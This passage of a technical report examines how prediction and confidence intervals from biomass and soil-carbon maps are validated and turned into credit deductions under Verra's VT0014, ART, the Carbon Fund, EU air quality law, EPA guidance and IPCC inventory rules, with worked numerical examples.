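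The most accurate map for single pixels may also be a poor choice for a total, for which a map with more scatter but less bias can be better. Hudak, Bakken and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative evaluation of forest aboveground biomass density map products in Oregon*, compared ten maps with ground data. Maps based on airborne lasers agreed best with plots and individual forest stands, while maps based on Landsat satellite images agreed best with averages for counties and for hexagons of 64,000 hectares. However, many of the maps were trained on the inventory plots, and only the comparison with stands was fully independent.

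### Recent uses for crops and deforestation

*Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) uses random samples to correct a mapped area rather than an amount of biomass. The researchers drew equal numbers of points from land mapped as tree crops and from all other land, then labelled each point by eye on detailed satellite images. Weighting the two groups by their mapped areas gave a corrected total of 10.99 million hectares. The correction doesn't change the map itself, so adding up the map's pixels still gives a different total. They left countries with few tree crops out of the correction because the results there were too uncertain.

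*Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) applies a decision tree to make better use of predictions. With 800 labelled samples, its confidence intervals for the average deforestation rate in the Amazon were 9% narrower than those from PPI++. PPI++ would need roughly 970 samples to match that precision.

Researchers also use maps to study relationships, such as how tree cover changes with distance from a road. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) extends prediction-powered inference to estimating these relationships and warns that coefficients estimated from a map alone may be biased. The method assumes, as all these methods do, that the ground measurements come from a probability sample.

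### When the correction fails

Wadoux and Heuvelink note that inference from a sampling design, like Wieczorek's conformal results, requires every place to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Roadside plots don't meet this requirement. Suppose a map is right on average beside roads but 20 tonnes per hectare too high in the interior, which makes up 90% of the forest. Roadside plots would show no average error, although the map's average for the whole forest is 18 tonnes per hectare too high. Measuring more roadside plots would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

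An existing national inventory can provide a suitable sample, but Sialelli and colleagues point out that its definitions must match the map's. If the inventory counts only land above a certain tree cover as forest and the map includes sparser woodland, its plots can't correct the map's total.

Even with random plots, a correction for a whole region may be wrong for parts of it. Mozer shows this for experiments that apply one average correction to both the treated and the untreated group. The same error can arise when a carbon project compares its forest with a reference area. Suppose the map is 20 tonnes per hectare too high in the project and 5 tonnes per hectare too low in the reference area. A shared correction shifts both averages by the same amount, so the project's advantage remains overstated by 25 tonnes per hectare however many plots the developer measures. Each area needs its own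 correction, based on its own plots.

### Treating whole areas as calibration units

Conformal prediction could avoid both a correlation model and local plots by treating whole areas as the units. The score for each calibration area would be the difference between its true average and the map's average. As with the calibration regions described earlier, a finite 90% interval requires at least nine areas, drawn at random from the same set as the new area. The areas should also be similar in size, because errors cancel out more in larger areas.

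The true averages are unknown, but the map-maker could use survey estimates instead. The interval would then be a range for the result of a similar survey of the new area, rather than for its true average. Suppose the map's average errors vary between areas with a standard deviation of 15 tonnes per hectare, and each survey has a standard error of 8.5. The combined standard deviation is 17.2, so with many calibration areas the 90% interval would be about ±28 tonnes per hectare instead of ±25. If the errors are normal and independent, this wider interval contains the true average about 94% of the time.

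This approach could work for units like Oregon's hexagons, which have about 30 plots each, but areas with that many plots usually don't need it. For a country without an inventory, the calibration units would have to be other countries. Hudak and colleagues cite a count of 41 countries with full inventories and regular updates, which is more than the minimum of nine. But those countries aren't a random sample of the world's forests. The reasons a country has no inventory, such as poverty, conflict or remote terrain, may also affect how its people use the forest and how large the map's errors are.

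## How carbon-crediting rules use uncertainty

A country without a forest inventory or a farm without soil samples can't show how accurate a map is on its land. Organisations that issue carbon credits can respond by requiring measurements from the land that earns the credits or by issuing fewer credits when an estimate is imprecise. Verra, a non-profit, does both in its rules for soil carbon maps. Its Verified Carbon Standard has more than 2,400 registered projects in 126 countries, according to Verra's *Request for Applications* (2025).

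The rules are in Verra's *Estimating Organic Carbon Stocks Using Digital Soil Mapping* (August 2025), usually called VT0014, and cover cropland and grassland. Perennial, a company that maps soil carbon for agricultural projects, developed them with Verra.

### The VT0014 procedure

In VT0014, "calibration" means training a model and "validation" means testing it. A project developer has to take these steps:

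1. Train a model to predict the tonnes of carbon per hectare in the soil. The training data can come from anywhere and can even be simulated.
2. Collect soil samples inside the project area and keep them out of training, or use cross-validation.
3. Calculate a 90% prediction interval for each test sample. Any method is acceptable if at least one peer-reviewed article in a journal in the Science Citation Index describes it.
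4. Check that at least 90% of the measurements fall inside their intervals, that R² is above zero, and that the average error is not significantly different from zero in a t-test at the 5% level.
5. If the model passes all three tests, average its predictions over the project area and calculate the variance of that average.
6. Repeat the estimate at a later date to find the change in carbon, and subtract the change at control sites if the project has them.
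7. Multiply by 44/12 to convert carbon to carbon dioxide, and use the variance of the result to calculate the uncertainty deduction.

The developer has to repeat the tests at least every five years. If a model fails any of them, Verra issues no credits until the developer has retrained it and it passes.

The project's auditor hires an independent modelling expert to review the tests. The expert must have at least five years of relevant experience, disclose any conflict of interest, and confirm that there were enough test samples and that they came from inside the project. Verra publishes the expert's assessment along with the developer's report on the model. By July 2026, Verra was putting newly approved experts on a waiting list until demand increased, according to its *VT0014 Estimating organic carbon stocks using digital soil mapping, v1.0* (2025).

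### Measuring locally instead of trusting a transfer

VT0014 largely avoids the problem of using a model outside the region it was trained in, because the test samples come from the land that earns the credits. If a model trained in Iowa is used in Kenya, Kenyan soil samples can reveal whether its errors are larger there or the same predictors go with different amounts of carbon. A developer who adds new land to a project must show that the model is valid there too.

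Verra's module for process models, which simulate how soil gains and loses carbon, instead allows developers to test the models on published data from other sites with similar conditions. In Verra's *Summary of Public Consultation*, Perennial argues that VT0014 is stricter because it isn't based on the assumption that a model that works in one place will work in another. This is an advantage because relation shift can occur even between sites with similar conditions.

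Projects still have to take soil samples, but Perennial expects them to need far fewer than if they measured the change in carbon from samples alone, and presents this as a benefit for smallholder farms. Boomitra, which has a soil project in India with more than 100,000 farmers, told Verra that large projects need mapping to be viable at current credit prices. It also objected to a draft rule requiring crews to sample within six weeks of the date the map represents, because mapping and grouping that many farms takes more than six months. Verra changed the rule to require sampling in the same season.

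VT0014 permits conformal prediction under its broad rule on interval methods, but doesn't name it. Verra also summarises 18 influential soil-mapping studies. Four of the summaries mention quantile regression forests, and none mentions conformal prediction. It is unclear whether any credited project has used conformal intervals. Verra publishes the model reports, so the first project to use such intervals under VT0014 should be easy to identify.

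A developer using conformal prediction would need one set of samples to set the interval width and a separate set to test coverage. VT0014 would allow the first set to come from outside the project, but the coverage guarantee would then not apply inside the project.

### Passing the coverage test by chance

The coverage test uses intervals that should contain 90% of the test measurements on average, and it requires at least 90% to fall inside. In the consultation, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign pointed out that a perfectly calibrated model will fail about half the time. With 100 independent samples, a model with exactly 90% coverage passes if ten or fewer measurements fall outside their intervals, which happens 58% of the time.

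The table shows the chance of passing for different numbers of independent samples.

| Actual coverage | 10 samples | 30 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 27% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 54% | 32% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 74% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| 95% | 91% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

More samples make a poor model much less likely to pass, but they also slightly reduce the chance of passing for a model with exactly the right coverage. The exact number of samples also matters. With 19 samples, a model with 90% coverage can miss only one and passes 42% of the time. With 20, it can miss two and passes 68% of the time.

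Conformal calibration doesn't solve this. Suppose a developer sets the interval width using 100 random samples from the project and tests the intervals on another 100. The intervals pass if at least ten of the 20 largest errors among all 200 samples are in the first group, which happens about 59% of the time.

The easiest way to pass is to make the intervals wider. If errors follow a bell curve, widening correct 90% intervals by 13% raises their coverage to about 93.7% and their chance of passing with 100 samples from 58% to 95%. There is no upper limit, so even uselessly wide intervals would pass. Widening the intervals wouldn't affect the other two tests, which use only the predictions.

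Developers can also retrain a model that fails and test it again. Verra requires the test data to stay independent but doesn't limit the number of attempts. A model with 85% coverage has a 32% chance of passing on 30 samples. If the developer collected 30 new samples after each failure and retraining didn't improve the coverage, the chance of passing within three attempts would be 69%.

The table shows that a model with 85% coverage is more likely than not to pass the tests with a sample of ten, although Perennial says that a small or manipulated sample is unlikely to pass. VT0014 sets no minimum sample size, so preventing such a small test depends on the modelling expert's judgement.

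A fixed sample size and a lower pass mark would make the result more predictable. If Verra required 100 random samples and allowed up to 16 misses, a model with 90% coverage would pass 98% of the time, and one with 76% coverage would pass only 4% of the time. However, a model with 85% coverage would still pass about two-thirds of the time.

### A weak test for bias

The test of the average error becomes stricter as the number of samples grows. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 tonnes of carbon per hectare. With 30 samples, the standard error of their average is 3.7 tonnes, so the model passes if its average error is less than about 7.5 tonnes in either direction. With 1,000 samples, the limit is about 1.2 tonnes.

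If the model really predicts 3 tonnes too much on average, it passes about 87% of the time with 30 samples and less than 1% of the time with 1,000. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to collect fewer samples. The University of Illinois and Indigo Ag, a company that develops soil carbon projects, raised this problem. Indigo Ag suggested setting a maximum acceptable bias.

These limits are large compared with what a project might achieve. In a University of Illinois example, soil gains 1.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare over five years. A bias that is the same at both dates cancels out when the change is calculated, but one that differs between dates, or between the project and its control sites, does not.

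A project needs four estimates, one for the project and one for its control sites at each of two dates. Seqana, a German soil-mapping company, calculated that if the chance of missing a bias in each estimate is 20%, the chance of missing at least one could be 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). This is a worst case because it assumes that all four estimates are biased by the amount the test is designed to detect.

Perennial declined to add a requirement for statistical power, the chance that a test detects a bias of a given size. It argued that soil maps are usually accurate at a single date, that nobody knows the size of the effect in advance, and that Verra would have to weigh the cost of more samples against the harm from an undetected bias. The last point is reasonable, but if the sample size is left open, each developer and expert has to make that trade-off instead.

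The University of Illinois proposed including the average error and its uncertainty in the final estimate instead of assuming that a model has no bias if that error is not significant. If the project and control maps each had an average error with a standard error of 0.5 tonnes, VT0014 would leave out about 0.7 tonnes of uncertainty in the difference between them.

The requirement that R² exceed zero is also easy to meet. A map passes if its squared errors are even slightly smaller than those from predicting the average of the test measurements everywhere. The data company Treefera called this threshold unexpectedly low. Perennial responds that an imprecise map will lead to a large deduction.

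### When the samples aren't random

The pass rates above assume that the test samples represent the whole project. VT0014 states that these samples should be chosen by probability sampling. If the developer can't do this, Verra accepts other samples as long as the developer can justify treating the unsampled places as *missing at random*. A measurement is missing at random if, after allowing for other factors, whether it is missing doesn't depend on what its value would have been.

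That is easy to accept when bad weather prevents a crew from collecting 15 of 1,000 planned cores, but much harder when the crew samples only the fields it can reach. If accessible fields make up 30% of a project and the intervals there have 92% coverage, but coverage in the other fields is only 76%, coverage for the whole project is about 81%. The map would probably pass a test that used only accessible fields, and taking more samples there would make a pass more likely.

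This exception brings back, on a smaller scale, the problem that local testing was meant to solve. Perennial acknowledges that the model has to be similarly accurate in sampled and unsampled places, but the samples can't show whether it is. The expert must explicitly confirm that the assumption is reasonable, so the decision again depends on judgement.

NMI-agro, a Dutch soil research company, told Verra that crews often take samples near roads and access points. It warned that the draft rewarded developers for choosing similar spots, because a model can reach 90% coverage there with few samples. The University of Illinois recommended comparing the predictors at the test sites with those across the whole project. The comparison would reveal unsampled soils or slopes, much as the area of applicability does, but it wouldn't detect relation shift between accessible and remote fields.

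Perennial responded that developers must document the sampling plan in advance, that auditors and experts check it, and that the records include the location of every sample. These checks should make it difficult to discard bad results afterwards, but they are less useful if the original plan covered only convenient fields.

### Where the deduction comes from

The number of credits a project loses depends on the variance of the average change in carbon, which has to include the covariance of errors at different places. The prediction intervals in the coverage test don't directly determine this deduction. Verra accepts without further justification Wadoux and Heuvelink's method for calculating this variance, and allows other methods that meet certain conditions.

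Under their method, unnecessarily wide intervals increase the deduction, because the standard deviations in the variance calculation must come from the same process as the tested intervals. If a developer makes every interval 13% wider to pass the coverage test, the standard error of the average and the deduction also rise by 13%. NMI-agro had asked for the text to mention this penalty, because otherwise developers might think wide intervals had no downside. If a developer uses another approved method to calculate the variance, interval width may affect the deduction less.

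Correlation between errors affects the uncertainty of the average but not the intervals for single places, so the coverage test can't check it. A developer who underestimates the correlation can pass all three tests and still get a deduction that is much too small.

VT0014's safeguards require developers to have enough samples within 500 metres of each other, compare several correlation functions, and show the expert how well each one fits. The University of Illinois modified Verra's example code to make it more realistic and regularly got poor fits, even though the procedure met the rules. It recommended including the correlation function's uncertainty in the calculation. Perennial replied that it had found no published studies of how this uncertainty affects the variance of an average, and that Verra can't adopt a method without peer-reviewed support.

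Soil projects are particularly sensitive to correlation because they earn credits for a small difference between large numbers. If the average stock has a variance of V₁ at the start and V₂ at the end, the variance of the change is

V₁ + V₂ − 2ρ√(V₁V₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors at the two dates. Suppose each average has a standard error of 1 tonne of carbon per hectare, for both the project and its control sites. The project gains 1.5 tonnes and the control sites gain 0.5, so the net gain is 1 tonne. If ρ is 0.8, each change has a variance of 0.4, and the net gain has a standard error of √0.8, or about 0.89 tonnes.

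Verra's main methodology for agricultural land, VM0042, bases the deduction for uncertainty on the probability that the true removal exceeds the credited amount. For example, if that probability had to be 70%, the deduction would be 0.524 × 0.89, or 47% of the estimated gain. The deduction would be 23% if ρ were 0.95, and the project would earn no credits if ρ were zero.

An error in the first version of VT0014 shows how much this step can affect the number of credits. The formula multiplied the variance by 44/12 to convert carbon to carbon dioxide, but it should have used the square of that ratio because variance has squared units. This made the standard error too small by a factor of 1.9. In the example, the mistake would have reduced the deduction from 47% to 24% and increased the credits by about two-fifths. Verra's *Corrections to VT0014 Estimating Organic Carbon Stocks Using Digital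 Soil Mapping, v1.0* (2025) fixed the formula and the example code seven weeks after the first version was published. None of the three model tests could have detected the mistake, because they check predictions at single dates.

### Deductions for forests

ART, the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions, issues credits to countries and large regions for reducing deforestation. Version 2.0 of its standard, TREES, from 2021, sets the deduction with one formula:

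deduction = 0.524417 × H / 1.645006,

where H is the half-width of the 90% confidence interval, as a percentage of the estimated emission reduction. Dividing by 1.645 converts the half-width to a standard error. Multiplying by 0.524, the 70th percentile of the standard normal distribution, then lowers the credited amount to a level that the true reduction has a 70% chance of exceeding. This holds if the errors are normally distributed around zero and the confidence interval is correct.

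The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, which the World Bank manages, pays countries for reducing emissions from forests. Its Carbon Fund sets aside a share of the reductions in a reserve, using tiers instead of a formula. Both programmes find the confidence interval with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. Neither prescribes a method for calculating the prediction intervals on a map.

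The table compares the two rules. The last two columns give the chance that a country receives credit or payment for more than its true reduction, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Half-width of the 90% interval | ART deduction | Carbon Fund set-aside | Chance of over-crediting, ART | Chance of over-crediting, Carbon Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.8% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 9.6% | 4% | 30% | 41% |
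| 42% | 13.4% | 8% | 30% | 38% |
| 60% | 19.1% | 8% | 30% | 41% |
| 100% | 31.9% | 12% | 30% | 42% |
| 150% | 47.8% | 15% | 30% | 43% |

The Carbon Fund's largest set-aside is 15%, which applies to any half-width above 100%. Countries with very uncertain estimates therefore lose much less than under ART's formula. The set-aside also jumps at tier boundaries. Reducing the half-width from 31% to 30% halves the set-aside from 8% to 4%, while reducing it from 60% to 31% has no effect.

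Suppose the 90% interval around a country's estimate should have a half-width of 42%, but the country calculates 30%. As in the running example, which has the same ratio, the interval's actual coverage is only 76%. The error lowers the ART deduction from 13.4% to 9.6%, so for an estimated reduction of one million tonnes the country receives about 904,000 credits instead of 866,000. The chance of over-crediting rises from 30% to 35%.

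This effect is fairly small for such a large mistake, because the formula deducts less than a third of the half-width. A bias can have a larger effect. Suppose a country's emissions from deforestation fall from 10 million tonnes to 8 million, and each figure has an independent 90% interval of ±5%. The reduction is 2 million tonnes with a half-width of 32%, so the ART deduction is 10.2% and the country receives 1.8 million credits. If its biomass map overstates the carbon in every hectare by 20%, the true reduction is only 1.67 million tonnes, and the country receives about 8% too many credits even after the deduction.

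Gold Standard, another organisation that issues credits, also applies an uncertainty deduction in its soil carbon rules. Developers can use published models as well as soil measurements if they show that the models suit the project's conditions. This allows projects where sampling is too expensive, but the approach relies on judging how similar two places are, which Perennial wanted VT0014 to avoid.

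### What the rules reward

Deductions give developers a reason to measure more carefully. Under ART's formula, reducing the half-width from 42% to 21% on a million-tonne reduction earns about 67,000 more credits. If the uncertainty comes from random field plots, halving the half-width takes about four times as many plots, which may be worth the expense.

But the formula gives more credits for a narrower interval, whether it comes from measuring more plots or from ignoring part of the error. In the earlier case, understating the half-width by 12 percentage points earned the country 38,000 credits without any fieldwork. Even an honest developer has a financial reason to choose the method with the smallest variance when several published methods are acceptable.

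Indigo Ag described a similar problem with the choice of model. A soil map might explain 90% of the variation in carbon, with 88 percentage points coming from predictors that never change, such as soil type and long-term climate, and only two from satellite data that change from year to year. Such a map could easily pass the tests at both dates even if it detected changes in carbon poorly. A developer could build many such maps and choose the one that gave the most credits.

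Indigo Ag and The Nature Conservancy therefore asked Verra to test predicted changes against repeated soil samples. Perennial replied that testing the stock at each date is already strict and that the variance of the change accounts for the remaining uncertainty. Testing each date with a large sample would catch a map that became seriously biased at one of them. But with 30 samples and errors of 20 tonnes, a map could be wrong by several times the expected gain and still pass.

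Seqana proposed using the local samples to correct the map's average, as the difference estimator does. A developer could then earn credits even with a model that failed VT0014's tests, though a poor model would lead to a larger deduction. Perennial rejected the idea as outside the tool's scope, because VT0014 bases its estimates on the model rather than on the sampling design.

The disagreement is partly about the cost of sampling. Suppose a project's 100 random samples show that the map is 3 tonnes too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. The average error isn't statistically significant, so VT0014 leaves the map's average unchanged. The difference estimator would subtract the 3 tonnes, but its standard error would be 2 tonnes, twice the net gain in the earlier example. Measuring the same places at both dates would help if the map's errors there were similar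 each time. Otherwise, the project would need many more samples. VT0014 can give a smaller standard error from the same samples, but only by relying on its model of how the errors are correlated.

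## Uncertainty rules for air quality and national greenhouse gas inventories

Air quality authorities and compilers of national greenhouse gas inventories also use models to fill gaps between measurements. They have no credits to sell, so a wide interval does not directly cost them money. The European Union (EU) limits how far an air quality model may differ from the monitors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks countries to estimate an interval for their inventories and use it to decide what to improve. The EU's modelling rules, the IPCC's general guidance on uncertainty, and US guidance on unmonitored places do not mention conformal prediction or require anyone to check the coverage of prediction intervals.

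### When a model can stand in for a monitor

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2881* (2024), each member state divides its territory into zones. The role of modelling depends on how polluted a zone is compared with the legal limit and with a lower level called the assessment threshold:

- Below the threshold, modelling alone is enough.
- Between the threshold and the limit, monitors are compulsory. The state can operate up to half fewer than the usual minimum if modelling or temporary measurements fill the gap.
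- Above the limit, monitors are compulsory, and from June 2028 the state must add modelling or temporary measurements.

Member states have until 11 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to FAIRMODE (2025), a European network of air quality modellers. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)542* (2024) lists an annual limit for fine particles of 10 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), to be met by 2030.

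### How much error the EU allows

From 2030, the annual average at a permanent monitor may have an uncertainty of up to 3.0 µg/m³ or 30%, whichever is higher. The two are equal at the limit of 10 µg/m³. Uncertainty here means half the width of a 95% interval. A model may have up to 1.7 times as much uncertainty, or 5.1 µg/m³ at the limit.

To test the model, the authority calculates an indicator at every suitable monitor in the area the model covers. For annual averages it is

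|model − monitor| / √(U_model² + U_monitor²),

where each U is an uncertainty. The indicator must be no higher than 1 at 90% or more of the monitors. With the largest permitted uncertainties, the denominator is √(5.1² + 3.0²), or 5.9 µg/m³.

This works like a coverage test for a band of ±5.9 µg/m³ whose width is set by law, not for an interval that the modeller reports. The pass mark leaves some room for chance. If errors follow a bell curve and both uncertainties are at their maximum, about 95% of monitors should fall inside the band. A model with 30 independent monitors would then pass 94% of the time, whereas Verra's VT0014 test often fails intervals with exactly the right coverage.

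But the band is very wide. If every monitor recorded 10 µg/m³, a model that predicted 5 at all of them would pass, with an indicator of about 0.85. A separate test applies to daily averages, but its band is even wider.

A model can meet the 90% requirement and still fail throughout a region, just as prediction intervals with correct marginal coverage can. For example, a national model tested at 100 monitors could fail at all ten in a mountain region and still pass. The monitors also aren't a random sample of the map, because authorities choose some sites for their high pollution and others to represent typical exposure.

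Some models use monitor readings to correct their maps, which makes them look accurate at those monitors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1208* (2026), which applies from 30 June 2028, requires modellers to test such models only against measurements the models didn't use. The recommended method is cross-validation that leaves out one monitor at a time.

In a city with several monitors, however, the missing monitor's nearest neighbours still contribute to the map. The test therefore resembles Sen and Saha's random folds more than their held-out states, where coverage was lower. If a state operates fewer monitors because it has a good model, it also has fewer places to check whether the model remains accurate.

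### A town near the limit

Suppose a model predicts an annual average of 8.5 µg/m³ in a town without a monitor. The table shows three possible 95% intervals, assuming that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Half-width | 95% interval | Includes the limit of 10? | Chance that the true value exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.4 | 7.1–9.9 | No | 2% |
| ±2.0 | 6.5–10.5 | Yes | 7% |
| ±5.1 | 3.4–13.6 | Yes | 28% |

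If the modeller reports ±1.4 but ±2.0 is correct, the interval's actual coverage is about 83%. The authority would conclude that the town meets the limit, even though it could not be sure without measuring. Among 100 such towns, about seven would exceed the limit instead of two. In the last row, which uses the largest uncertainty that the directive allows for a model, 28 would exceed it.

None of these intervals changes the legal finding, because the authority compares the prediction itself with the limit. With a prediction of 8.5, the town has no modelled exceedance in any of the three cases. The interval can only influence what the authority does voluntarily, such as sending a temporary monitor.

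The legal consequences of a prediction of 10.5 depend on whether an existing monitor "represents" the town. If none does, the state can measure there or let the modelled exceedance count. It has two calendar years to set up a permanent monitor, or one calendar year to set up temporary measurements. If the state already operates fewer monitors because it uses modelling, it has to measure.

If a monitor does represent the town and its reading is below the limit, the state can choose not to report the exceedance. A monitor can represent places in its zone that have similar pollution sources and a modelled concentration within 15% of the modelled value at the monitor. With a modelled value of 9.2 µg/m³ at the monitor, the upper limit is 10.6, so the town's 10.5 could go unreported. These limits come from the same model, and its permitted error of 5.1 µg/m³ is several times the tolerance of 1.4.

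The rules are stricter in the opposite case, when a monitor shows an exceedance but the model predicts a lower value. The state can't use the modelled value to clear the area that the monitor represents, and it must consider whether the model needs a review. This protects people near monitors, but it doesn't help a town far from any monitor where the model predicts 8.5 and the actual concentration is 11.

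### Unmonitored places in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives modelled values less legal weight. States with polluted areas must show that their plans will bring the air within national standards. EPA's non-binding *Modeling Guidance for Demonstrating Air Quality Goals* (2018) describes a test that focuses on existing monitors. A state can add an "unmonitored area analysis" to look for high concentrations elsewhere, and some pollution rules recommend or require one.

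The analysis has four steps:

1. Interpolate the monitor readings to cover the whole area.
2. Adjust the result with a chemical transport model, which simulates emissions, weather and chemistry.
3. Multiply each value by the relative change that the model predicts between the base year and the future year.
4. Check whether any place would still exceed the standard.

Suppose interpolation gives 9.0 µg/m³ at a place between monitors. The transport model predicts 12 there and 10 at the monitors, so the adjusted value is 9.0 × 1.2, or 10.8. If planned controls reduce the modelled concentration by 15%, the future value is 9.2.

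The second step is necessary because simple interpolation averages the monitor readings, so it can't produce a value above the highest reading. Using the model only for ratios also removes some of its bias. If the model's estimates are 20% too low everywhere, the ratio of 1.2 stays the same. But if they are 20% too low only at the unmonitored place, perhaps because the emissions data omit a local source, the ratio falls to 0.96 and the adjusted value to 8.6. Readings from the existing monitors would not reveal this error.

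EPA sets no maximum uncertainty for these values and doesn't ask for an interval. In a footnote, it suggests checking the interpolation by removing monitors one at a time or in groups. Removing groups would be more informative for places far from any monitor. States should consult their regional EPA office about whether to do the analysis and how to use the results. A high modelled value can help a state decide where to put a new monitor, but it has no automatic legal effect under the guidance, unlike in the EU.

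### Confidence intervals for national totals

A greenhouse gas inventory estimates a country's total emissions and removals, so its intervals are confidence intervals. The IPCC's chapter *Uncertainties* (2006) makes a 95% interval part of "good practice", the standard that inventories should meet. Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues update that chapter in *Uncertainties* (2019) and explain two ways to combine errors.

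The simpler approach is error propagation. If U₁ and U₂ are the half-widths of two 95% intervals, as percentages of the estimates x₁ and x₂, and the errors are independent, then

U for the product = √(U₁² + U₂²),

U for the sum = √[(U₁x₁)² + (U₂x₂)²] / |x₁ + x₂|.

If a country clears 10,000 hectares of forest (±10%) and each hectare loses 100 tonnes of carbon (±20%), emissions are 1 million tonnes (±22%). If regrowth elsewhere removes 0.6 million tonnes (±30%), net emissions are 0.4 million tonnes (±72%). The percentage is so much larger because subtracting the regrowth reduces the total but increases its error.

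These equations work best when uncertainties are below about 30% and the intervals are symmetrical. They can treat errors only as independent or fully correlated. For other cases, the IPCC recommends Monte Carlo simulation, which can include partial correlations and asymmetrical errors. The 95% interval then runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated totals.

The choice between the equations and simulation may matter less than the inputs. In a worked example on methane from dairy manure, Paciornik and colleagues got ±35.2% from the equations and ±36.4% from a simulation that included correlations. Both methods only pass on the uncertainties that the compiler enters. If the interval for carbon per hectare is too narrow, the interval for the total will be too narrow as well, however many simulations are run.

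A country should document its results, including any causes of uncertainty it couldn't quantify, and write an improvement plan that prioritizes the largest sources of error. The country doesn't have to reach a particular level of precision. Compilers should correct known biases before calculating the uncertainty interval, because the interval mainly describes random error.

### Factors and maps from elsewhere

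Countries without their own data can use a default factor, such as a global average for the carbon that a type of land gains or loses. The IPCC calls this a Tier 1 method. Tier 2 uses factors based on national or regional data, and Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements. Paciornik and colleagues warn that a default factor may be biased in a country whose conditions differ from the global average, and advise moving to a higher tier.

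The IPCC similarly warns about extrapolation, which means using a model outside the conditions where its predictions are known to be valid. In "hidden extrapolation", each input is within its usual range but nobody has validated the model for that combination. A biomass map trained abroad could involve either kind. The IPCC adds that unrepresentative data typically lead to bias. Compilers should prevent or correct this bias where they can, but the general chapters don't require local plots before a country uses a factor or model from elsewhere. The guidelines' separate volume on land use has more detail.

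When a country applies an average to a specific area, Paciornik and colleagues recommend calculating the interval from the standard deviation instead of the standard error, which makes it wider. Suppose 100 forest plots average 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare, with a standard deviation of 60. The standard error of the average is 6 tonnes, so the 95% interval for the whole forest is ±8%. For a specific deforested area, the interval is ±78%.

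That interval is cautious for a large area, where some of the variation between hectares cancels out. It is still better than ±8%, which assumes that people clear a random sample of the forest. If the average came from plots abroad, neither interval allows for differences between the forest there and the country's own.

The United States has estimated changes in cropland soil carbon with all three tiers. The 95% interval was ±59% of the estimate with default factors, ±40% with factors based on 100 regional experiments, and ±16% with a process model. The compilers also compared the process model with independent soil measurements and used the differences to correct its bias and estimate its precision. This comparison is stronger evidence that the estimates improved, which narrower intervals alone wouldn't show. It is close to the local testing that a map needs, but it didn't test whether the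 intervals had 95% coverage.

Errors in a default factor can also cancel out when a country reports its change in emissions. If clearing falls from 10,000 hectares to 8,000 and the country uses the same factor in both years, calculated emissions fall by 20% whatever the factor is. The equations therefore treat errors in a factor as fully correlated between years unless the compiler specifies otherwise. But if clearing has moved from sparse forest to dense forest, the correct factor has risen, and the reported 20% fall may be wrong even though its interval is narrow.

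### Who checks the intervals, and who pays

| | EU air quality | US unmonitored places | IPCC inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a coverage check compulsory? | No, but 90% of monitors must agree with the model within a set band | No, although EPA suggests cross-validation | No, although compilers can compare models with measurements |
| Where must the test measurements lie? | At monitors in the area the model covers | No requirement; the suggested check uses existing monitors | No set location, but data should represent national conditions |
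| Who bears the cost of an interval that is too narrow? | Residents near a missed exceedance | Residents near a missed exceedance | Mainly people affected by climate change, in any country |

The EU check is the strongest of the three because it compares the model with measurements from the area where the authority uses the model. But the monitors can be far from the places where the model matters most. A country may have none of the measurements relevant to its inventory, yet the compiler can still report an uncertainty interval.

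In both settings, an interval that is too narrow mostly harms people other than those who calculated it. When an authority wrongly rules out an exceedance, residents continue to breathe polluted air. EUbusiness reports that people whose health suffers will have a right to compensation if EU air quality rules are violated. But a resident of a town without a monitor would probably struggle to prove a violation when the official map shows 8.5 µg/m³.

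An uncertainty interval that is too narrow can lead a country to spend money improving the wrong part of its inventory. Suppose a country emits 5 million tonnes from energy, ±3%, and 1 million from clearing forest. If the compiler reports ±10% for the forest estimate, it accounts for about 31% of the combined variance, and improving the energy data looks like the priority. If the correct figure is ±40%, the forest estimate accounts for 88%, and the country should pay for forest plots instead.
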